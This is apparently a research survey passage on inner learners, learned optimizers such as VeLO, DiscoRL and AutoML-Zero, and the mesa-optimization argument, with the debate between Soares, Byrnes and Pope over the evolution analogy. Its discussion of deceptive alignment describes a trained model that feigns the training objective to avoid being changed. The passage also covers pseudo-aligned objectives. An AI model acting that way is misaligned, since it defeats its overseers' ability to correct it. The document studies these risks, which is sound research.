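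Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network uses the simpler, general solution. Later the loss term overtakes it. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which memorizing takes over:

N* = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, the outer exponent is 2. If adding tasks then doubles the complexity term and halves the loss advantage, the change takes 16 times as long to occur.

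Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to 11 training runs at a time. The formula then closely predicted the transformers' outputs on regression, classification and estimating the contents of an urn. For regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average, including for numbers of tasks and steps left out of the fit. However, the test used sequences from the training tasks, so it does not show how well the formula predicts behaviour on new tasks.

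*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simplified model and derives the extra loss of a network that is learning the training topics themselves. This loss is DK/(2NT), which equals one divided by twice the number of training tokens per parameter of the process that generates the text. With ten tokens per parameter, the extra loss is 0.05, and twice as many topics need twice as many tokens to reach the same value. If there are enough topics, the network first learns in context and later switches to using the topics it has learned. The in-context phase lasts longer when there are more topics.

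*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that training loss always falls, while loss on new tasks rises if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. Earlier theory had derived a sharp transition at a critical level of task diversity for unstructured tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms this transition and reports that it does not depend on the tasks used for testing.

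Whether generality worsens results on the training tasks may depend on the type of learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total amount of data the same. With more tasks, a learner with fixed features did better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, while a learner that could adapt its features mainly improved on new tasks.

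### Where the results agree and conflict

Across these studies, an inner learner appears when tasks call for different behaviour, the input does not reveal the task, and storing every answer would take a lot of capacity. The inner loop must also be long enough for the gains from learning to outweigh the time spent on it. Lange and Sprekeler drew a new task for every lifetime, but their networks still did not develop inner learning when lifetimes were short. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calculates a similar effect for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. A predictor that only has to recognize one of 128 known patterns is close to its best after about 100 items, while one that estimates the pattern from scratch needs about 10,000 items to catch up.

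Penalties on the weights favoured learning in three of the studies, but their effect depends on which weights they act on. In the orientation experiment, ordinary weight decay on all the weights of one method reduced the error only from 8.48 to 6.86, while the targeted penalty reduced it to 2.89. Singh and colleagues' comparison of layers also suggests that the choice of weights matters.

The effect of network size is less clear. Larger transformers moved from memorizing to learning in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, but in Raventós and colleagues' smaller experiments they raised the threshold for learning. Wurgaft and colleagues saw more memorizing when they widened the layers between the attention layers. A plausible explanation is that a network first needs enough room for a learning procedure, and that any further room makes memorizing easier. The wider embeddings that preserved in-context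 learning for Singh and colleagues do not fully fit this explanation, unless they mainly reduced the competition for space.

Researchers disagree most about what happens in very long training. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers four times longer, found the same threshold, and took this as evidence that networks above it settle on the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks moved slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks. By their formula, the change can take arbitrarily long when the two solutions make nearly the same predictions, so a fourfold extension is a weak test. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the network is moving towards the memorizing solution all along, and that a rough early version of it happens to resemble the general one. On that account, in-context learning in these experiments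 is a stage of unfinished memorizing, and adding tasks only prolongs it.

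## What these cases show about mesa-optimization

The safety worry is about trained systems that search for actions or plans that score well on an objective of their own. These are a narrower class than inner learners. Hubinger and colleagues argued for this worry in 2019, before most of the large searches described above, so those searches offer a partial check on the argument.

### From selecting a model to selecting an objective

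The argument of Hubinger and colleagues runs as follows:

1. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, selects a model by its score on a base objective, such as the average reward in a set of training environments.
2. On some tasks, a model that runs its own search does well, so the base optimizer may find one. This model is a mesa-optimizer. (The name comes from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta".)
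3. The mesa-optimizer needs a mesa-objective to rank its options. The base optimizer scores only the resulting behaviour and never inspects this objective.
4. Many different mesa-objectives lead to good behaviour in training. In new situations, the behaviour follows whichever one the model happens to have.

In symbols, with weights θ and a policy π,

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

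The weights determine the mesa-objective, the mesa-objective determines the policy, and only the policy gets a score. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that expresses what the programmers want. When the scorer in one language-model search accepted a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, the fault was in the base objective.

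A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things then behave identically. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things will skilfully navigate to the furniture.

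The learned objective can differ from the base objective in several ways. A cleaning robot that maximizes how often it sweeps a dusty floor does well in training, but might later scatter the dust to sweep it up again. A robot that minimizes the amount of stuff in existence will clean only as long as it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. A network may also be unable to represent the base objective exactly.

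Hubinger and colleagues expect such proxies to be common because they save computation. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who also wants to avoid pain has a reason to protect its toe without doing that calculation.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" identifies deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. Here a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective during training only to stop the base optimizer from changing it. This requires a model that cares about what happens after the next weight update, knows something about how training selects it, and expects the selection to end.

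### The conditions and the experiments

Hubinger and colleagues did not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so an experiment at the time would probably have needed an artificial set-up. They would also have had trouble recognizing one, because researchers could see little of how networks work inside and had no precise, general definition of an optimizer. They therefore reasoned about which tasks and base optimizers would favour mesa-optimizers.

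Their main claim about tasks is that variety favours search at run time. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the candidates. The base optimizer has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a model that can do x bits of search by itself, and the rest is spread evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

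(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best choices are:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

With one kind of situation, inner search adds almost nothing. With a hundred, the base optimizer does best to spend everything on it.

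The experiments on task diversity fit this pattern, from Chalmers's ten tasks to the thousands that Kirsch and colleagues needed. They also show a weakness in the assumption that the difficulty f(x) of finding a learner does not depend on N. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, more tasks made the learner more valuable but also harder to find, because the plateau before the network found the general solution grew longer.

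Hubinger and colleagues discuss this difficulty separately and call it reachability. Gradient descent and evolution improve candidates in small steps, so they need a path on which nearly every step helps. One AutoML-Zero run followed such a path, in which a flawed form of gradient descent appeared first and later mutations repaired it.

They also expect a bias towards simple models to help, because a general procedure can be shorter than a list of answers. Training on one long maze might be enough to produce a maze-solving program, since that program can take less space than a record of every turn. The weight penalty that Yin and colleagues used to discourage memorizing had the predicted effect. AutoML-Zero's run on a single teacher network did not produce a general procedure, because the winning program stored the teacher's weights. But that search put only slight pressure on programs to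 be short, so it is a weak test of the prediction.

Memory should also make inner learning more likely, since a model that can save intermediate results has more time to compute. RL² and the evolved robot controllers did their learning in memory. A penalty on running time should make inner search less likely, but none of the experiments above isolates that effect.

All of this evidence is about whether networks learn, while the argument about mesa-optimization depends on whether they search. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these search possible weights for ones that score well, so a transformer that takes gradient steps in its activations qualifies. But a network that counts heads and tails and outputs the right probability learns just as well, with no obvious search or objective. The experiments support the predictions about when an inner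 learner appears, but they provide little evidence about how often that learner is an optimizer.

### Where each learner's objective comes from

Lion and VeLO are products of meta-optimization, which Hubinger and colleagues exclude from their subject. The exclusion is less clear-cut for systems whose outer loop also influences the inner learner's objective.

| Case | What the outer loop scored | What the inner learner works towards | Source of that objective |
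|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Predictions on validation examples | A smaller error on each training example | The search, using the correct answers it was given |
| Lion | Performance of small trained models | A lower training loss, with a limit on the weights | The designers for the loss, the search for the limit |
| VeLO | Training loss at the last step | A lower training loss | The designers |
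| DQNReg | Average return | Reward minus 0.05 per step | The designers for the reward, the search for the subtraction |
| DiscoRL | Estimated return of the agents | Outputs close to the meta-network's targets | The search |
| CG-FPD | Best return during training | Plans with high predicted reward and survival | A language model and selection |
| RL² | Total reward per environment | Nothing explicit | Unknown |

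Evolution produced the line in AutoML-Zero that subtracts the prediction from the correct answer. The designers had put the answer and the prediction in separate memory slots and scored the predictions, so there was little else worth computing. But the search had some freedom over how to use the error. The program that won on photographs divides its gradient by the gradient's length, so only the sign of the error matters. Apart from a scale factor for each image, this is the update that reduces absolute error rather than the more usual squared error. The two can favour different predictions. If the same input comes with the answers 0, 0 and 3, squared error is lowest when predicting 1 and absolute error when predicting 0. Selection picked this inner objective over the textbook one because it served the outer objective better.

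Lion receives its gradients from a loss that the user supplies. Its weight decay also puts a hard limit on the size of each weight, which is 1/0.4602, or about 2.2, in the raw evolved program. Nobody asked for this limit, which arose because evolution replaced AdamW's division with a sign function and kept the decay. VeLO has even less room for an objective of its own, because its inputs describe the user's loss and its outer loop rewards lowering that loss by the end of the run.

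DiscoRL goes further, because a network that no person wrote sets the targets its agents learn to match. People chose the rewards, but the rewards affect an agent's weights only through this network. An agent could therefore match its targets perfectly and still play badly.

CG-FPD, the rule that a language model wrote in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, comes closest to meeting the literal definition. It samples sequences of actions, scores each with an explicit formula and favors the best. Its objective is written in readable code, which makes it much easier to check than a neural network's.

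*Risks from Learned Optimization* described RL² and the similar work by Wang and colleagues as the closest existing research had come to mesa-optimizers. The network uses the reward, since it performed at chance on bandits without that input, but this doesn't show that it aims to increase the reward. It may have learned only a procedure that happened to earn reward in training, without representing any objective.

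### Looking for a conflict

None of these studies reports an inner learner that competently pursued something other than what the outer loop scored. The closest case follows from the formula for DQNReg, which makes an agent act as if the reward for every step were 0.05 lower. This hardly matters in a task that gives a reward of 1 per step. But in a game that gives 0.01 per step and lets the player quit at any time, playing on forever with a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. A DQNReg agent with accurate predictions would value each step at −0.04 and playing on at −4, so it would quit immediately.

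This is a calculation, not a reported experiment, but it has the structure of pseudo-alignment. Selection on one set of tasks favoured a changed objective, and the change would work against the original objective on another set. The change is easy to spot because the formula is one line long. A similar change hidden in a network's weights would show up only as strange behaviour.

Other failures look more like incompetence. VeLO's walker that learned only to stand still had probably failed to learn, and nothing suggests that standing still was its goal. Luo's agents that followed targets from a mismatched memory scored almost nothing, but the score does not show whether they had learned some other behaviour well. A meta-overfitted optimizer is likewise bad at lowering the loss on large tasks, and it does not lower some other quantity instead.

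These cases show no clear conflict, but that is weak evidence that conflicts are rare, because the experiments measured scores and were not designed to look for conflicts. A better test would copy the red-door example. Researchers could train a recurrent network on bandits in which a lamp lights up whenever an arm gives a reward, then test it on bandits in which an arm other than the rewarding one lights the lamp. A network that explored, found the arm that lights the lamp and kept pulling it would have learned the wrong objective, whereas random play would only show that the network had stopped working.

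None of the learners described here could plausibly be deceptive, because they have no apparent way to represent the process that selects them, let alone predict that it will end.

### The analogy with evolution

People who expect mesa-optimizers to cause problems often cite human evolution, an outer process that produced inner optimizers with different goals. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

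Nate Soares puts more weight on it. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects the system's good behaviour to fail at the same time. He compares this failure to human evolution, in which apes ate because they were hungry, and their descendants did not start eating for the sake of genetic fitness once they could reason about it.

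Soares explains the asymmetry by comparing good capabilities to a well that many kinds of training slide into. The same lessons about accurate thinking apply everywhere, so they reinforce one another. But the well does not determine what the system optimizes for, and he sees no comparable pull towards the objectives that people prefer. He does not mean that the system must rewrite itself, since humans far outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

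His coworker Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a related reason in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes at length. Gradient descent corrects a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but it does not correct an objective that fits the training cases and is wrong elsewhere, because that objective causes no errors in training. This is the fourth step of the argument by Hubinger and colleagues, and it does not depend on evolution.

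### Byrnes and the lead designer

Steven Byrnes accepts that inner objectives could be dangerous but doubts that AI will develop the way brains did. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) breaks the analogy into three parts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of problems that people can.

- **Outer + Inner:** people write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
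- **Outer As Lead Designer:** the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so that people do not know how the inner one functions.
- **Inner As AGI:** the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running.

Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these. Tuning a few settings of a human-made algorithm lacks the second. A system that must keep editing its weights to think lacks the third, and he sees human learning this way. He therefore compares the genome to source code and a lifetime of learning to a training run. He leaves evolution out of the comparison because engineers write the source code, as evolution did the genome.

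Byrnes argues that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take weeks to run and rest on simple principles. If one run of a brain-like learner took months, programmers would study each result and fix the code themselves instead of waiting for a search to do it. A learner inside a network's weights could also use only that network's operations, which he thinks could slow it down by orders of magnitude.

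A commenter replied that AutoML-Zero and similar projects already search for learning algorithms, and that Co-Reyes and colleagues had evolved temporal-difference learning, the idea behind Q-learning. Byrnes answered that their search added at most 104 bits to thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the designers had made sure temporal-difference learning was among the options.

The other symbolic searches support him. In Chalmers's experiment, one string in 1.5 million encodes the delta rule, so specifying it takes about 20 bits. The space of nine-statement programs for Lion corresponds to about 91 bits, and the restricted AutoML-Zero run to about 123. People could read the results of all these searches.

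VeLO and DiscoRL fit Byrnes's account less well. The recurrent network in VeLO has more than a million weights, and its developers say they find it hard to understand what it does. They do know why it learns, because they gave it the gradient and the ingredients of Adam. Byrnes also wrote in 2021 that he knew of no from-scratch search for a learning algorithm that had led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL's reported results weaken this point, although its designers still supplied value functions and backpropagation.

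Networks that learn in their activations are a harder case for Byrnes. Gradient descent designs the learning procedure, and the finished network learns without further help, so RL² is a tiny example of the arrangement he considers unlikely. Several commenters raised the same objection about GPT-3, which can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Byrnes concedes that this is a kind of learning but does not think it can grow into an AGI. He argues that solving hard problems means building many new ideas on one another, and that activations hold far less information than weights do.

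One commenter replied that an AI could write to an external memory instead of its weights. Another expected training, through meta-learning, to shape how the inner algorithm edits its own weights. A third thought the slowdown from running inside a network would be well below tenfold. They mainly disagreed about whether a reasonably efficient AGI needs to change its own weights after training, which the small experiments in this field cannot settle.

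These cases do bear on another of Byrnes's arguments, that the more a network knows at the start, the less it gains by learning during a task, so it is hard to train for both. Singh and colleagues' finding that in-context learning fades supports him, but more varied training data delayed the fading, and Kirsch and colleagues obtained a general learner by adding tasks. The two goals do conflict, but the conflict does not make such learners impossible.

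Byrnes told a commenter that the post does not argue against worrying about AI safety. He worries that a learning algorithm written by humans could acquire the wrong aims as it learns, a problem he considers different from the evolutionary one but no easier.

### Pope and the deleted learners

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human progress sped up for a reason that does not apply to AI. Each generation of animals learns a great deal and then dies, and evolution keeps only slight genetic changes. Human culture broke this pattern by passing some knowledge on to the next generation.

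By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes one step. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The speed-up was sudden because brains had been learning all along, but what they learned had been lost. To repeat it, Pope writes, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective does not refer to human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer one, and let it run without supervision.

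Pope adds that developers do not train AI by running many learners from scratch and deleting each one. But the searches in the preceding sections often do this. AutoML-Zero and VeLO, for example, discard every trained model and keep only its score. Pope knows of such methods but considers them too inefficient to matter. He cites MAML, where later work got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner loop.

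That result does not hold for VeLO, which became unreliable on runs longer than those in its meta-training. Searching for a learning rule seems to require long inner runs. The disparity is still far smaller than in evolution, since VeLO's longest inner runs had 200,000 steps, about one six-thousandth of Pope's figure for a human generation. VeLO's outer loop also scored precisely what its designers wanted, a low training loss. These searches therefore share evolution's wasteful structure but meet none of Pope's three conditions in full.

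Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are different training runs of the same design, because every human brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. He is rejecting the common view that evolution trained humans in one environment and deployed them in another. The same distinction applies to DiscoRL. A new agent that learns *NetHack* under Disco103 is a fresh training run, and only the rule is operating outside the conditions that produced it. To find out whether the agent ends up with the wrong objective, researchers would have to examine what it learns from the rule in *NetHack*, because the rule's behaviour on Atari would not show this.

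Byrnes also finds the evolution analogy poor, but he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025) lists three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. Pope's explanation, the passing on of knowledge, covers mainly the first. An AI with all three could move far beyond existing human knowledge, but Byrnes judged that the public models of the time lacked at least one. The new options such an AI created would also take it into situations unlike its training, as contraception and ice cream did for humans. A commenter under Pope's post similarly suggested that a language model might take off once it could keep learning reliably on its own.

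### Research as the outer loop

If a single training run is more like a lifetime than like evolution, evolution's counterpart may be the research that leads from one model to the next. A commenter under the 2021 post suggested adding this to Byrnes's comparison. Code libraries compete over thousands of days, as genomes compete over millions of generations, and companies and researchers keep the libraries that work better. The base objective would then be whatever makes code spread, including profit and academic prestige, and no single loss function expresses it.

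Pope's argument about waste applies here too. Developers train most new models from scratch, but each generation uses far more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would use only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would not produce a sudden jump. Researchers also keep papers, code and data, so this outer loop has had a culture that passes knowledge between generations from the beginning.

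The automated searches take over part of this loop. They generate candidates, select them by experiment and build on the winners, which are Byrnes's three ingredients in a narrow form. People still decide what the search can express and which proxy tasks to trust. They also intervened throughout, for example by replacing accidental step sizes in AutoML-Zero's programs and changing VeLO's training tasks during the run. Byrnes distinguishes testing an idea by experiment from judging beforehand whether it makes sense. Evolution uses only experiment, and he thinks this works only where an enormous amount of trial and error is possible. AutoML-Zero meets this condition, with up to trillions of tiny programs to test.

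Language models trained on the research literature can propose sensible changes to a program without trying millions of bad ones. In the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, the model also received the training statistics and error messages of earlier programs. The search discarded the trained agents but used some information from their runs to produce the next candidate, a little like culture passing knowledge between generations.

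Pope thinks progress could still accelerate sharply in two ways, one of which is AI systems contributing to AI research. He expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans, and thinks people could study the process as it develops. The most direct attempt at this kind of self-improvement used VeLO to train its own successor, and produced nothing better than tuned Adam. But VeLO can only adjust weights, so this is weak evidence about systems that write code and plan experiments.

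Pope also writes that training a language model with Lion instead of Adam should hardly affect how nice it is, because its values come mostly from its data. This is plausible for rules that only follow a supplied loss more efficiently. It is less reassuring for rules like DiscoRL's, because they determine what the agent learns to predict and which actions it learns to prefer.
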